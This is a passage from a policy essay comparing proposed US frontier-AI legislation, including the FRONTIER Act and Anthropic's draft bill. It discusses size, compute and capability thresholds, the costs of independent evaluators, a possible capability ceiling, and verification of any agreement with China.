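The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on developers' size, according to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the tiers are based on revenue and resources. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes duties that depend on what a system can do, with the lightest duties for companies that only use other developers' tools. In all three accounts, most of the burden falls on the few companies that train frontier models.

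Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework, which would exempt universities and most start-ups, but probably not a company trying to join the frontier. OpenAI may have needed around $10 billion of research compute to produce GPT-5, so a serious challenger would pass $1 billion in research spending long before it caught up. It might then have the same duties as Anthropic while earning less than a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue.

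The draft bill sets a harm threshold for when a court may halt a model, which has drawn criticism for being too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) says the government couldn't regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This overstates the problem, because developers would still have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control would be grounds for a halt, so AI-powered fraud on any scale would not qualify.

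The draft would also stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has a self-interested reason to want this, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Involving a judge would protect any lab from a government that wanted to punish it, but would also slow the response to an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

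Neither bill limits how fast labs may improve their models. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That would help, but labs could still race as long as they met the safety requirements.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In his follow-up essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The two positions are compatible only if those three subjects are exceptions. A single national rule is cheaper for a small lab to follow than several state rules, but states could not strengthen it if it were weak.

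### Designs that reduce the conflict

Government rules remove the antitrust problem, because a lab that obeys the law isn't colluding with its rivals. They also bind labs that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. But they take time to pass. In September, Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing on his bill in November. They also carry political risk, because a government that can stop a model for safety reasons may also use that power against a lab it dislikes, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests.

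A threshold based on training compute is easier to administer than one based on capability. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing for any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could change this definition only with Congress's approval. Because training becomes more efficient each year, a fixed threshold helps followers, who can reach the same capability without the same duties, but it also leaves dangerous capabilities outside the rule. A threshold set just below GPT-5's training compute would not have covered DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is nearly equal to GPT-5 in capability.

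Spending thresholds have a similar weakness. They protect small companies from costs they can't afford, but a small company with a distilled or stolen model may be as dangerous as a large one. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but it requires reliable tests, and labs have an incentive to understate their models' capabilities to stay just below it.

Independent evaluators let labs trust one another's claims without exchanging secrets directly, but they can be expensive. Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. At $200 million a year, the contract would cost about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A lab with $500 million in annual revenue would have to spend 40% of it on the same service. The article also questions METR's independence because of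 its funders' ties to Anthropic.

A smaller lab would presumably need less evaluation, but it would still have fixed costs. A levy of 0.3% on every covered lab's AI revenue would raise about $200 million a year from Anthropic and $1.5 million from the lab earning $500 million. If a regulator used the money to hire and assign evaluators, labs also couldn't choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would instead license competing verifiers and revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Competition might improve their methods, but a bad verifier could approve a dangerous model before anyone noticed.

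The most direct way to address the concern that a joint slowdown would entrench leading labs is to set limits that bind them before their followers. A capability ceiling does this automatically, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while others catch up. If the leader must instead solve a specified safety problem before going further, and then share the solution, followers can meet the same requirement with less work. Antitrust law is also more lenient toward sharing safety findings than toward other forms of cooperation.

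A ceiling would require the leader to give up its lead, so the leader would have a strong reason to oppose it or move its most advanced work elsewhere. More labs would also reach the dangerous level at about the same time, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes less care when it has a close rival. A ceiling therefore protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, unless it stays in place until the safety problem is solved.

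If only American labs capped their models at today's level, the United States would soon have to lift the cap or lose its lead, because Chinese models, at their average lag, would reach that level in about seven months. Amodei wants any agreement with China to be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating "would not be militarily existential". The New Indian Express compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to let them in.
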